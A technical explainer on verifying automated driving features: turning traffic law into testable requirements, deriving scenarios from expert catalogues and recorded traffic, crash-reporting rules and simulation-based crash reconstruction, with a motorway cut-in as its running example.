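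The formula also shows that the rule places no requirement on the distance during those three seconds, which is easy to miss in prose. If the gap were 20 m and the feature did nothing, it would hit the other car after 2.4 seconds without breaking the rule. The team therefore needs a separate requirement about collisions and a definition of which car counts as the one in front. In an example from *MakSafe* (2026), a framework for checking road rules, a car about to change lanes satisfies a two-second rule if it goes left and violates it if it goes right, because a different vehicle would then be ahead.

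When the Munich engineers checked more than 2,500 recorded vehicles, only 62.92% complied with the safe-distance rule. A feature that imitates typical drivers would therefore often break the law as the engineers formalised it. But they chose the three seconds and the braking strengths themselves, and a court might choose different values.

Rules can also conflict. Manas and colleagues describe "rulebooks", which rank rules so that a car may cross a line to avoid a collision. Without such a ranking, a car that swerved correctly would fail the lane-keeping test. They add that most research still covers only some traffic rules, such as those for motorway driving, and that encoding one country's full code remains daunting.

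### Language models as translators

Language models could do some of this work. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) reports that TR2MTL, a tool built on GPT-4, translated traffic rules into temporal logic with 72.91% accuracy.

Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 translate twenty rules into Prolog, a logic programming language. German courts had derived all twenty from a single road marking, the solid white line. The model got 15 right with a prompt that made it identify who does what and describe the scene before writing code. It got 12 and 11 right with two simpler prompts that included worked examples. With only twenty rules, a lead of three could be due to chance.

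The kinds of error matter more to a test team than the error rate. GPT-4.1 wrote "safe distance" as a named condition with no number, turned "stop until the light turns green" into a ban with no end, and did not consistently settle which of two conflicting rules took priority. The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of GPT-4.1 and would probably make fewer timing and priority mistakes, but even they cannot extract a threshold that the law does not contain.

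Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, worked with 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law and a small open model, Qwen3-8B. They first trained the model to match each provision to the road situations it covers. The trained model found 95.3% of the applicable situations, missing about one in twenty, and 76.3% of its matches were right. Without training, it found just as many, but only 19.3% of its matches were right. Missing a provision from a requirements list is worse than including a superfluous one, because a reviewer can delete an extra provision but may never notice that one is missing.

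The model then generated statements of what a car must and must not do in 896 combinations of road features. It scored 0.733 for duties and 0.772 for prohibitions, compared with 0.234 and 0.152 for the untrained model. These scores measure word overlap with human-written answers, not the share of requirements that are correct, so an answer with "left" in place of "right" would score only slightly lower.

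The same method worked better as a monitor. At a Chinese driving competition, Jian and colleagues used it to check whether 20 automated vehicles obeyed traffic law as they drove. More than half failed to give way when required, and 85% crossed lane markings illegally. Experts confirmed all the monitor's findings. For now, a language model can write a useful first draft of a requirements list, but an engineer and a lawyer have to check every requirement.

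### Three requirements for one cut-in

"Keep a safe distance when a car cuts in" can now become three requirements. The safe distance comes from the braking formula. The 3-second and 2 m/s² limits also come from Maierhofer and colleagues, who treat braking harder than 2 m/s² as abrupt. All other numbers are invented.

| | Normal response (N1) | Emergency response (E1) | Edge of the ODD (B1) |
|---|---|---|---|
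| **Conditions** | Dry road, own speed 60 to 130 km/h; braking at up to 2 m/s² is enough to restore the safe distance within 3 s | As N1, but 2 m/s² is not enough; braking at 7 m/s² from 0.5 s onwards would prevent contact | Lane markings end ahead; the takeover alert has started and the user has not responded |
| **Response** | Safe distance within 3 s, braking no harder than 2 m/s² | No contact; safe distance within 5 s | N1 or E1, whichever applies, until the user takes over or for at least 10 s after the alert |
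| **Source** | StVO section 4(1); Annex II, 1.1.2 and 1.1.3 | Annex II, 2.1.1; STPA, late brake command | Annex II, 3.1; the user's role at Level 3 |
| **Example test** | At 120 km/h, a car 10 km/h slower pulls out 15 m ahead | At 120 km/h, a car 30 km/h slower pulls out 25 m ahead | The E1 test, 2 s after the alert starts |

All times in N1 and E1 are measured from the moment the other car touches the marking. Which of them applies depends on the cars' speeds as well as the gap. In the N1 test the gap is only 15 m, but the cars' speeds are similar, so braking at a little over 1.1 m/s² restores the safe distance. The E1 test has a longer gap but needs braking at 2.9 m/s².

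E1 allows five seconds because matching speeds alone takes nearly three seconds in the hardest cut-ins it covers. This departs from the published formula, and the team has to record the reason. Cut-ins where braking at 7 m/s² could not prevent a collision need another requirement, to reduce the impact speed.

The limit of 7 m/s² after half a second also rests on a claim about what a competent and careful driver could avoid. The draft UN guidance on that standard, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, does not treat any one approach as better, so the team may derive the limit in its own way. B1's weakness is that governments have not agreed when a handover begins, so the team has to choose a starting point, here the start of the alert, and revisit it once they agree.

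Each requirement has an identifier and links to the dated version of its source, its test cases and their results. ISO 34505, the standard on test cases, includes a step for relating scenarios to requirements before the tests and a traceability check after them. If a German court reinterprets section 4(1), the team can follow the links to N1 and find the tests to repeat. The team can also use the links to find requirements that no test covers, and tests that serve no requirement, whose failures would have no clear meaning. The record should show who chose each number, so that no one later mistakes a chosen value, such as the three seconds, for a legal requirement.

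### Requirements that resist testing

The European Commission's safety requirements for automated vehicles include "predictable and careful behaviour". Predictability depends on what other drivers expect, which instruments on the test vehicle don't record. Engineers therefore test substitutes, such as whether the car brakes without cause. Maierhofer and colleagues found that 94.93% of recorded vehicles avoided unnecessary braking, as they defined it, which gives a baseline for comparison.

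A substitute measure can reveal that a car is unpredictable, but a car that passes may still be unpredictable. For example, a feature might stay within every limit but confuse the driver following it by slowing, speeding up and slowing again when another car cuts in. To catch this, a team can ask people to drive near the feature and rate it, or compare how often drivers brake hard behind it with how often they do so behind human drivers on the same road. Both methods are slower than a simulated test, and the ratings will vary between countries.

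Other requirements are clear but too broad to verify by testing alone. The Commission's text also requires that the vehicle not cause any foreseeable and preventable accident. No number of test runs can show compliance, though one can show a violation, so the company has to argue for compliance in its safety case, with test results as part of the evidence.

Some requirements are better checked by inspecting the design than by running the car. Annex II forbids a system to weigh people's lives by personal characteristics when a collision is unavoidable. If the software receives only the position, size and speed of each person, a reviewer can confirm from the design that it does not use age or sex. A reviewer can't confirm this for an end-to-end system that works from whole camera images, because the characteristics are visible in the picture. The team would have to simulate the same unavoidable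 collision many times, changing only the person, and compare what the car does.

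## Building scenarios from specifications

Requirements N1, E1 and B1 have only one example test each so far. To find more, a team can search recordings of real traffic or work from what engineers already know about roads, drivers, sensors and tyres. A team can work from engineering knowledge before the first prototype drives, and can produce situations that no fleet has recorded.

ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022) defines a critical scenario as one with at least one risk factor, a condition that makes harm more likely or more severe. Its annexes cover traffic, perception and vehicle control separately. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) uses the same three groups, because a vehicle has to perceive, decide and act, and something can disturb each of these. It gives enough detail to follow the method through for a cut-in.

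### Crossing tasks, roads and other drivers

The team first lists the driving tasks that the ODD requires. The motorway feature has to keep its lane and may have to change lanes. The team then lists the road layouts where these tasks occur and the manoeuvres other road users could make there, and crosses the three lists.

The Japanese framework combines four layouts (plain road, merge, exit and intersection), three tasks (going straight, changing lanes and turning) and three kinds of movement by another vehicle (going straight, changing lanes or swerving, and turning). The association subdivides these movements by direction of travel and keeps only the 58 combinations that can occur, of which the cut-in is No. 4.

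Eighteen of the 58 scenarios take place at intersections, so the motorway team can drop them. Separated carriageways also rule out most oncoming traffic, but wrong-way drivers sometimes enter motorways, so the team has to decide whether they are reasonably foreseeable and record its reasons.

Each numbered scenario covers several situations. In No. 12, where both vehicles change lanes, the other vehicle may be ahead, behind or alongside. The 58 scenarios involve only two vehicles each. To cover three, the association combines events in sequence, as when the car ahead brakes hard, the test vehicle starts to swerve, and a third car moves into the space the test vehicle was heading for. There are eight separate pedestrian scenarios, four of them away from intersections. A team testing a motorway feature needs those four because people get out of broken-down cars.

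### Adding disturbances

The association then adds disturbances of perception and vehicle control to the traffic scenarios. "Rain" is too vague a disturbance to test without naming its effects on the vehicle. Drops weaken the signals the sensors receive, which disturbs perception, and a wet road reduces grip, which disturbs vehicle control.

The framework sets up a grid for each type of sensor. The rows are possible causes of trouble, such as dirt, spray or a metal barrier. The columns are the physical ways the sensor can fail, such as a weak echo or an overexposed image. Causes in the same column are interchangeable, so the team can test just one, provided that it is at least as severe as anything in the ODD and that the test environment can reproduce it. If fog and spray both weaken a lidar's returning light, testing the worse of the two may be enough. The team has to test for phantom objects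 as well as missed ones.

Disturbances of vehicle control include crosswind, potholes, a damaged tyre and poor grip. For Japanese motorways with a design speed of 100 km/h, the association expects stable driving down to a friction coefficient of 0.3, on curves with a radius of 460 m and in crosswinds of up to 10 m/s. It wants these conditions tested in combination.

Applying this to the cut-in reveals a gap in the requirements. Suppose a car pulls out 25 m ahead at a closing speed of 50 km/h. After a half-second delay, the feature must brake at 5.3 m/s² to avoid contact, as E1 requires on a dry road. On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.3, the tyres can deliver only about 2.9 m/s². At 100 km/h on an unbanked curve of 460 m radius, cornering needs 1.7 m/s² of lateral grip, which leaves roughly 2.4 m/s² for braking. E1 does not cover wet roads, so the team has to write another requirement,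 perhaps with a lower speed in rain, or remove heavy rain from the ODD.

### Six layers of a scene

A team that collects hundreds of conditions needs an agreed place for each one. The usual answer is a model that divides a scene into layers. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (2020) traces the idea back to a version with four layers: the road, adaptations of the road to a particular situation, the road users and the environment. Later versions separated the road from its signs and structures, and the current model adds digital information. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) builds on the six layers to make an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things, properties and relations. The right-hand column shows how the cut-in might fill them:

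| Layer | The cut-in |
|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance | Straight carriageway with two lanes, dashed marking between them |
| 2. Roadside structures | Metal barrier that reflects radar |
| 3. Temporary modifications | None, or roadworks that narrow both lanes |
| 4. Dynamic objects | The feature's own car and the slower car |
| 5. Environmental conditions | Dry road, low sun ahead |
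| 6. Digital information | Speed limit sent by a traffic control centre |

The layers work as a checklist. A team that has varied only the fourth layer can see that all its cut-ins happen on the same road in the same weather. But versions of the model assign some elements to different layers. Some put lane markings with the road and others put them with the signs, so if two companies pool their scenarios, a search for worn markings in one layer could miss those stored in the other.

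### A list made in a day

The French transport directorate's (DGITM) 2022 method also combines road layouts, manoeuvres, hazards and poor visibility. A hazard's description can include clues to what someone is about to do, such as a foot on the road or a person sitting in a parked car. DGITM left the vehicle's response out of the combinations because that response depends on the vehicle's design. Its 2022 lists also leave out malfunctions and passengers getting on and off.

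For collision scenarios, DGITM later recommended starting with the two road users and then placing them in different surroundings. The order is reversed for scenarios that call for caution, such as driving past a school, because the place matters more than what any one person does.

DGITM's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024) reports an attempt to write a finite list of functional scenarios. On 5 September 2024, officials from the transport and interior ministries met with two technical organisations and listed scenarios in seven families: manoeuvres from the driving test, common accidents, intersections, pedestrians and cyclists, knock-on accidents with a third road user, situations that call for caution, and courtesy. The lists contain 218 entries, some of them duplicates. Two entries describe cut-ins, one by a car that crosses several lanes, for example to reach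 an exit, and the other by a car with a very different speed. In another, a car swerves into the automated vehicle's lane to avoid a collision of its own.

Other catalogues are much shorter. DGITM counts about ten scenarios in the European regulation for fully automated vehicles and about 50 in an American list from 2018. These totals are poor measures of thoroughness because the entries differ so much in breadth, and one of the French entries, for example, is dense traffic.

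The seminar also suggested deriving scenarios from the most general rules of the highway code. DGITM sees little need for scenarios to check that a vehicle stops at a stop sign, and more need for them with vague duties such as joining a flow of traffic without priority. A motorway team could use the rule "do not be surprised and do not surprise others" to derive a scenario in which another car cuts in and surprises the feature, and one in which the feature surprises a car close behind by braking sharply.

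The ministry acknowledges that such lists have no regulatory value, that responding safely to every entry does not show that a vehicle is safe, and that generation methods cannot establish that no foreseeable scenario is missing. A list can still give an assessor reason to doubt that a company has considered everything foreseeable, for example if the company's ODD includes motorways but its design documents never consider a car swerving in to escape a collision. DGITM also wants official lists to stay general, so that each manufacturer has to work out the most severe version of each scenario and defend its choice.

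### Seventeen scenarios for a car park

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets out 17 test scenarios for automated valet parking at speeds of up to 30 km/h, divided into seven groups.

| Group | Scenarios | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Handing over and returning the car | 2 | The car drives from the drop-off area to a parking space |
| Override and deactivation | 2 | Someone outside the car interrupts the trip |
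| Collision avoidance | 4 | A small object lies in the car's path, behind a curve on a ramp |
| Traffic rules | 2 | Another car has right of way as the car leaves its space |
| Activation | 1 | The car park's equipment supplies unsuitable data, so the trip must not start |
| Perception | 2 | Something covers a sensor |
| Failures | 4 | The wireless link to the car park breaks |

Each entry has a purpose, a precondition and steps. For the small object, the precondition is that the car is already driving itself. The tester puts the object in the car's path, and the car should stop. When the tester removes the object, the car should continue. The tester has to repeat the test at up to eight places, including the top of a downward ramp and the middle of a parking space. The manufacturer selects the entries that fit its ODD. The approval authority sets the pass/fail criteria and can ask for further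 scenarios within the ODD.

Like the larger frameworks, the list covers driving tasks, layouts, other road users and disturbed sensors. It also covers failures, which the French lists of 2022 left out. Checking it against ISO's three groups shows that it has no entry for a wet or icy surface, even though a car on a slippery ramp may be unable to stop at the planned point.

The test object is another weak point. The regulation defines the "smallest relevant object" as the smallest vulnerable road user that the feature can detect and react to, and lets the manufacturer specify it. Read literally, this definition would let a feature that cannot detect a crawling toddler be tested with a larger dummy, unless the authority noticed and objected.

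### What the simulator reads

These catalogue entries are written in words, and a simulator needs a file. The Japanese framework converts each entry into one file for the road and another for the events, in a standard format, so that companies are not tied to one simulator. The best-known format for the events is OpenSCENARIO, from the standards association ASAM. In simplified form, its file for the concrete cut-in holds:

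| Part of the file | Contents |
|---|---|
| Road network | The name of the road file, with a straight carriageway and two lanes |
| Entities | The feature's car and the slower car, with their dimensions |
| Initial actions | The feature's car in the left lane at 120 km/h; the slower car 60 m ahead in the right lane at 90 km/h |
| Event | The slower car moves one lane to the left at 1.0 m/s |
| Start trigger | The gap between the cars has shrunk to 32 m |
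| Stop trigger | 15 seconds have passed |

The trigger is at 32 m because the scenario requires a gap of 25 m when the slower car touches the marking. If the lane is 3.5 m wide and the car 1.8 m, the car has to drift 0.85 m to reach the marking. That takes 0.85 seconds, in which the feature closes in by 7 m. A trigger at 25 m would have left a gap of 18 m at the marking, a noticeably harder test. The trigger distance also depends on the shape of the lane change, which the file specifies. A real driver moves sideways slowly at first, so a more lifelike curve needs an earlier trigger.

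Once the scenario starts, the feature's software drives its own car, and the file controls only the other car. The author can declare the speeds and the gap as named parameters so that a test tool can fill in new values from the logical scenario.

A program in Scenic, a programming language for scenarios, describes conditions that a scene has to meet, for example that the other car starts between 10 and 16 m away. The software then generates as many scenes as the tester wants. A Scenic program is therefore close to a logical scenario, while an OpenSCENARIO file with fixed values is a concrete one.

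### From a formula to a set of tests

A run in which no vehicle cuts in can't break a rule about cut-ins, so it doesn't test that rule. *STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) therefore generates tests from the precondition, the part of a formula that states when the rule applies.

Their example describes being overtaken: another vehicle is to the left of the test car or behind it, and later a car is in front. STADA turns such a formula into simulations in six steps:

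1. It splits each "or" into separate cases. Here a vehicle may be only to the left, only behind, or there may be vehicles in both places.
2. For each case it draws a graph of vehicles and lanes. The links between them state a relation and when it must hold, such as "ahead, eventually". The user limits the number of vehicles. STADA discards duplicates and contradictions, such as a car that is both ahead and behind.
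3. It uses Scenic to place the vehicles on the simulator's map so that the starting relations hold.
4. It chooses destinations that fit the later relations, finds several routes to them, and keeps the routes that differ most from each other.
5. During the run it speeds up the other vehicles when they are behind the test car and slows them down when they are ahead, which keeps them close enough to interact.
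6. It checks the recording to see whether the precondition came true and, if so, whether the test car obeyed the rule.

Saha and colleagues tested STADA with rules from Virginia's traffic law and two research driving systems in the CARLA simulator. The rules' preconditions could be met in 15 physically possible ways. STADA produced 12 of them in 80 simulations with either driving system. Random placement of the same number of vehicles produced two or three, and random placement of ten times as many produced five. STADA exceeded five after 10 to 12 simulations. ScenicNL, which uses a language model to write the Scenic program from a description, produced one or two. The comparison with ScenicNL is uneven because its programs compiled for only three of eight rules and it ran only 36 simulations.

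STADA did not cover every rule at first. One rule required two cars to reach an intersection within the same twentieth of a second, which never happened. STADA covered the situation after the researchers relaxed the rule to let the cars be there together at some later moment. Another rule required overtaking in the oncoming lane, which neither driving system did. A cautious motorway feature might similarly never change lanes in its tests, leaving its lane-change software untested.

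All the simulations ran on one map at noon in clear weather. STADA varies what the formula mentions, and these formulas did not mention rain. Its 80% is a share of situations created, so it does not show how many faults the method would find. STADA suits the step after requirements, when a team has a precise rule and wants to test every way it can come to apply.

### Language models as scenario writers

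Few companies have their requirements in temporal logic, but all of them have regulations written in prose. *Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn prose descriptions into Scenic programs. Of its 123 descriptions, 52 come from UN regulations on emergency braking, automated lane keeping and driver assistance, and the rest come from American crash data and a driving benchmark.

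The model splits each description into the road and positions, the test car's behaviour, the other road users, and the conditions for starting and ending. For each part, it receives three similar pieces of existing code. It then writes the code for the parts in order, so that each one fits the code already there. For the programs that ran, a human evaluator compared each layer with the description.

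Gao and colleagues ran two earlier systems on the same descriptions with the same model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. ChatScene assembles stored pieces of code, and NL2Scenic (2025) writes the whole program at once.

| System | Programs that ran | Match with the description, among those that ran | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat2Scenic | 76% | 76% | 58% |
| ChatScene | 30% | 37% | 11% |
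| NL2Scenic | 16% | 67% | 11% |

The 76% match is an average over layers. Chat2Scenic matched the road in 91% of cases and the weather and light in 96%, but the moving objects in only 58%, so the share of scenarios that were right in every respect could be well below 58%. A cut-in tests how the feature responds to another car's movement. If the program leaves that car in its own lane, the simulation runs smoothly, but the cut-in never happens and the feature appears to pass. Checking each recording against a formula for the cut-in, as STADA does, would catch this error without a human viewer.

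The Text2Scenario system produces OpenSCENARIO files directly from regulations and accident narratives. According to *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025), Text2Scenario remains sensitive to ambiguous wording, and language models in general can write a valid file for an implausible situation.

The prompting method made a great difference. Without any of the prompting aids, Gemini 3 Flash produced no programs that ran. Adding Scenic's documentation to the best set-up lowered the share of programs that ran from 76% to 57%. Newer models will probably write code that runs more often, but they will still have to fill in whatever the description omits. For example, Chat2Scenic defaults to clear weather at noon when a description does not mention the weather.

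### The situations nobody lists

All these methods start from something a person wrote down, and experts can list only what they can imagine. The French seminar gives some evidence of this limit, since its participants thought of scenarios missing from existing lists that experts had also written.

The usual argument for systematic combination is that it produces scenarios engineers would not think of. An engineer asked for dangerous cut-ins will remember a near miss or a well-known crash, but is unlikely to come up with a car that joins from a slip road on a bend, in low sun, two seconds after the feature has issued a takeover request. A grid of these ordinary elements produces the combination whether or not anyone has thought of it. This is a good argument where the risk lies in rare combinations of familiar elements, but the method requires a very large number of tests.

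Combining listed elements cannot produce a scenario that depends on an element missing from the list. If the list of other road users contains only cars and lorries, crossing it with every road and every kind of weather will never produce a motorcycle riding between two lanes. The Japanese association therefore had to add positions for motorcycles. DGITM acknowledges that scenarios may fall outside any fixed set of descriptors, and counts this as an argument against standardising them.

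The association defends its categories by arguing that they come from physics. A radar echo has a frequency, a phase and a strength, so even a phenomenon that nobody has thought of must disturb one of these or add unwanted signals. This argument is convincing for sensors, but less so for software, which can misread a clear image, and for other drivers, whose intentions physical laws do not limit to a short list.

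The scenarios also need an outside check, so the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association compares its scenarios with German, American and Japanese accident records to find crashes that fit none of them. This comparison can reveal a missing category of human accident, but not situations that human drivers handle without trouble and an automated system does not, because those situations would not appear in the records.

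## Building scenarios from field data

Recordings of real traffic can reveal situations that no expert listed and show how often each one happens. To build tests, a team searches the recordings for events such as cut-ins, measures each one and fits a probability distribution to the measurements. It can then replay the original events or draw new ones from the distribution.

### Finding the cut-ins

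Rules are enough to find most events. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) counted a cut-in whenever another vehicle changed lanes and ended up directly ahead of the test car, while the test car kept its lane. They applied ten such rules to highD, a public set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways, covering more than 40,000 km of driving by cars and lorries. They treated almost every vehicle in turn as the test car and assumed that it could see everything within 100 m. They found more than 237,000 scenarios, including 2,992 cut-ins, or about one every 13 km.

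For each cut-in, the motorway team would record the four parameters of its logical scenario when the other car touches the lane marking. The rule for identifying cut-ins has to cover unclear cases, such as a car that drifts half a metre over the line and goes back. *Identifying Scenarios in Field Data to Enable Validation* (2022) describes a finer method that recognises a scenario by the timing and overlap of simpler activities and events. Its results agreed with a manual check, but there were few recordings, and the paper recommends a larger set with hand-marked scenarios and better sensors on the recording cars.

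Sensor errors are not random. If a recording car tends to lose sight of vehicles right beside its front bumper, the rule will miss the cut-ins with the shortest gaps, which are the most useful for testing. Reviewers can estimate the share of false detections by watching a random sample of the detected cut-ins. If all 300 in a sample are genuine, the false share is probably below 1%. Estimating how many cut-ins the rule missed takes longer, because reviewers have to watch recordings in which it detected none.

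Clustering groups scenes without predefined rules. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on three-second scenes from highD with up to nine vehicles each. The network is trained to assign each scene to one of a fixed number of patterns and to rebuild the scene from that pattern alone. Scenes with the same pattern form a category.

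The engineers have to choose the number of categories. When Roßberg and colleagues raised it from 64 to 256, the rebuilt scenes came closer to the originals, but the network got no better at predicting whether a car would change lanes next. They concluded that there is still no reliable way to choose the number. Someone also has to look through the scenes in category 167 to find out what they have in common. Rules therefore suit events that engineers can define, such as the cut-in, while clustering is more useful for finding events that nobody has thought to define.

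### Keeping the parameters together

Fitting a separate distribution to each parameter is the simplest way to describe recorded cut-ins, but it can badly misjudge how often dangerous combinations occur. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of 10,000 recorded cut-ins have a gap under 15 m and 1,000 have a closing speed above 40 km/h. If the two were unrelated, about 100 cut-ins would have both. In the recordings only 10 do, because most drivers don't pull out 15 m in front of a much faster car. Sampling from the separate distributions would produce this combination ten times too often, and the simulated crash rate would be too high. Separate distributions can also make a combination too rare, for example if drivers in a hurry both accept short gaps and cross the lane marking quickly.

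Kernel density estimation avoids this by placing a small bell curve around every recorded cut-in and adding the curves together. To draw a new cut-in, the software picks a recorded one at random and shifts its four values slightly, so the new combination of values stays close to one that was recorded. The method can't generate cut-ins much more extreme than those recorded, and it can produce impossible values, such as a negative gap, which the team has to filter out.

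Alternatively, the team can fit each parameter's distribution separately and use a copula to describe how the parameters' ranks are related, such as whether the shortest gaps occur with the lowest closing speeds. The widely used Gaussian copula treats very extreme values as almost unrelated, which is a poor assumption for the extreme combinations in which crashes happen. Whichever method the team uses, most of the sampled cut-ins will be harmless, and finding the rare dangerous ones efficiently is part of test selection.

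### Replayed traffic and traffic that reacts

Replaying a recording avoids fitting errors because every movement in it really happened, but it causes problems when the system under test drives differently from the driver it replaces.

Suppose that in the recording a car pulled out 25 m ahead, then sped up, so the driver behind barely slowed. In the test, the feature takes that driver's place, but it is more cautious and brakes to 90 km/h at 2.9 m/s². A third car, 30 m behind at 120 km/h, continues as recorded and runs into the feature after about five seconds. A real driver would have braked, so the collision is weak evidence about the feature.

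Replay can also hide a fault. If another driver braked to let the recording car in, the replayed car will brake at the same moment even if the feature forces its way in. A recorded cut-in may also have depended on the original driver, because the other car might not have pulled into the gap if the feature had been following more closely. Replay is therefore most reliable for the first second or two, before the feature has moved far from the recorded path. A team can limit how far the feature may deviate from that path and discard the rest of the run once it exceeds the limit.

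Reactive traffic models let the other vehicles respond. A widely used one is the intelligent driver model, a formula from traffic research that sets a following car's acceleration:

a = A · [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (s* / s)²], with s* = s₀ + v · T + v · Δv / (2√(A · B))

Here v is the following car's speed, v₀ its driver's desired speed, s the gap, Δv the closing speed, s₀ the gap at standstill, T the time gap the driver keeps, A the maximum acceleration and B a comfortable braking rate. The desired gap s* grows with speed and closing speed. When the real gap is smaller than s*, the last term in the first equation exceeds 1 and the car brakes.

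With this model, the car behind would slow when the feature slows. But the model leaves out reaction time and driver distraction, so its cars almost always stop in time. A feature that brakes far too hard could pass thousands of simulated cut-ins without a rear-end collision.

Models fitted to recorded behaviour can include slower and less careful drivers. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* describes simulated motorway traffic generated from two sets of driving recordings at the University of Michigan, and measures automated vehicles' driving by their accident rates in that traffic. These rates depend on how well the simulated drivers match real ones, particularly in emergencies, for which there are the fewest recordings. A team can check the match by comparing simulated drivers with recorded drivers who were following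 a car that braked hard.

### What each source leaves out

Naturalistic driving studies put sensors in ordinary people's cars and record for months. The recordings include night, rain and uneventful driving, and they run long enough to show what led up to an event. The participants are usually volunteers who know about the equipment, so reckless drivers are probably rare among them. Each car also records only the traffic around it, in the area where its owner lives.

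A drone can film every vehicle on a stretch of road, normally without the drivers noticing. *The highD Dataset* (2018) requires such recordings to show uninfluenced behaviour and to cover every time of day, all environmental conditions and more than one piece of road. Drones have trouble covering all conditions because they can't film well in darkness or stay up in strong wind. Their recordings are therefore good evidence of how large the gaps between vehicles are in dry daylight, but provide almost no evidence of how drivers cut in on a wet evening. A drone in highD also covers only about 420 m of road, which a car at 120 km/h crosses in under 13 seconds.

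Police records cover crashes, which the other two sources lack. DGITM lists accidents as one of four sources of scenarios, along with the design process, risk analysis and driving. Police normally arrive after the crash and rely on damage, marks on the road and the accounts of people who may be at fault, so the speeds and gaps they record are often guesses. Their records also leave out near misses and many minor crashes. In-depth studies, in which investigators measure the scene and the vehicles, give better figures but cover far fewer crashes.

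Insurance claims include minor crashes that nobody reported to the police. They record damage and cost in detail but the movements before impact only briefly, and claimants have a financial reason to describe those movements in their own favour. All crash records also reflect human failings such as drunk driving and fatigue, so the most common crashes in them may not be the ones an automated system would have.

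Developers have full sensor recordings of their own incidents, along with records of the software's internal decisions. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that some events can be recorded only in customers' cars, such as unexpected driver takeovers and stops after the system reaches its limits. These are some of the most informative events for a Level 3 feature.

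The software also affects what its fleet encounters. If a feature leaves long gaps, other cars will cut in more often than they do around human drivers, and the cut-ins will be milder. Customers' cars often save data only when triggered by an event such as hard braking. If the feature fails to detect a car cutting in and the other driver swerves away, the customer's car may not brake hard and so may not record the event.

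### What American companies must report

Since 2021 NHTSA has required named companies to report crashes that happen while an automated system is driving or within 30 seconds of its use. It revised the rules with effect from 16 June 2025 and is keeping them in that form, as NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains. For automated driving systems they work like this:

| Event | Report |
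|---|---|
| A death, hospital treatment, an air bag deployment, a towed vehicle, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Within five days of learning of it |
| Any other crash with damage probably over $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month |
| A crash with less damage, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month |
| A crash with less damage in which another vehicle hit the automated one | None |
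| A near miss | None |

NHTSA expects about 5,400 reports a year on automated driving systems. It says the exemption filters out many cases in which someone hits a stationary automated car, and that reports of minor bumps have rarely helped its investigations. AAMVA, the vehicle officials' association, objected that these bumps can reveal faults, such as a car failing to detect an approaching vehicle and move away. AAMVA read the damage limit as applying to all monthly reports, but NHTSA still wants a report if the automated car hit something, however small the damage. The objection does hold for the exempt cases. For example, if the motorway feature brakes too hard when a car cuts in, and the car behind bumps it and causes $800 of damage, NHTSA will not receive a report.

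These reports have other gaps. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the data are not necessarily representative of all crashes. Companies with good remote data connections learn of more crashes, and first reports may contain unverified claims. Companies don't have to state how far their vehicles drive, so the reports can't show how often a type of crash occurs per kilometre. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was inside its ODD, and the written account of the crash. Testers need the last two to reconstruct the crash. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* criticised the revised rules for doing little about companies that fail to report.

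California now collects some of what the federal reports omit. Rules adopted on 28 April 2026 require companies to report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and distance travelled, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Hard-braking reports could capture a cut-in that almost ended in a crash.

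The state has also dropped its requirement to report every disengagement, meaning each time the automated mode was switched off. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* argues that those counts, which included routine and precautionary interventions, gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies now report only cases in which a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation keeps the system from driving reliably. The old counts did mix trivial and serious events, but the new wording seems to leave out some SOTIF problems, such as when a test driver takes over because the car misjudged a cut-in even though every part was working.

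### Rebuilding crashes in simulation

In the best-known reconstruction study, published in 2021, Waymo simulated fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, where it was already running driverless taxis. Its engineers worked out how the vehicles had moved before impact in 72 of the city's fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017. They then ran 91 simulations, each with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers.

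| Role taken by the software | Simulations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The road user whose unexpected move started the crash | 52 | No collisions |
| The road user who had to respond | 39 | 82% avoided, 10% less severe, 8% about the same |

In every case that stayed about the same, another vehicle hit the car from behind.

The first row is not surprising, since software that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights will not start the kind of crash that a speeding driver starts. The second row is better evidence of skill in an emergency. However, the other road users came from reconstructions of crashes with human drivers, so the study could not reveal new kinds of crash that the software might cause. Waymo was also testing its own product. In a 2022 follow-up, it compared the software with a model of an attentive human driver in some of these crashes, and it has since published crash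 rates from its driverless fleet. Both are more useful for judging whether a system drives well enough than for deciding how to build scenarios.

Expert reconstruction is slow, and several recent projects use language models for much of the work. *TRACE* (2026) starts from NHTSA's crash investigation reports. One program extracts the facts, a language model estimates how each vehicle moved, and another program runs the result in the CARLA simulator. TRACE takes the road layout from OpenStreetMap, so junctions have their real shape, which earlier tools only approximated. *Txt2Sce* (2025) generates scenarios from written reports, while *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) also uses the sketch of the scene that often accompanies a report. The sketch can show which lane a car came from when the written description is only that it "changed lanes".

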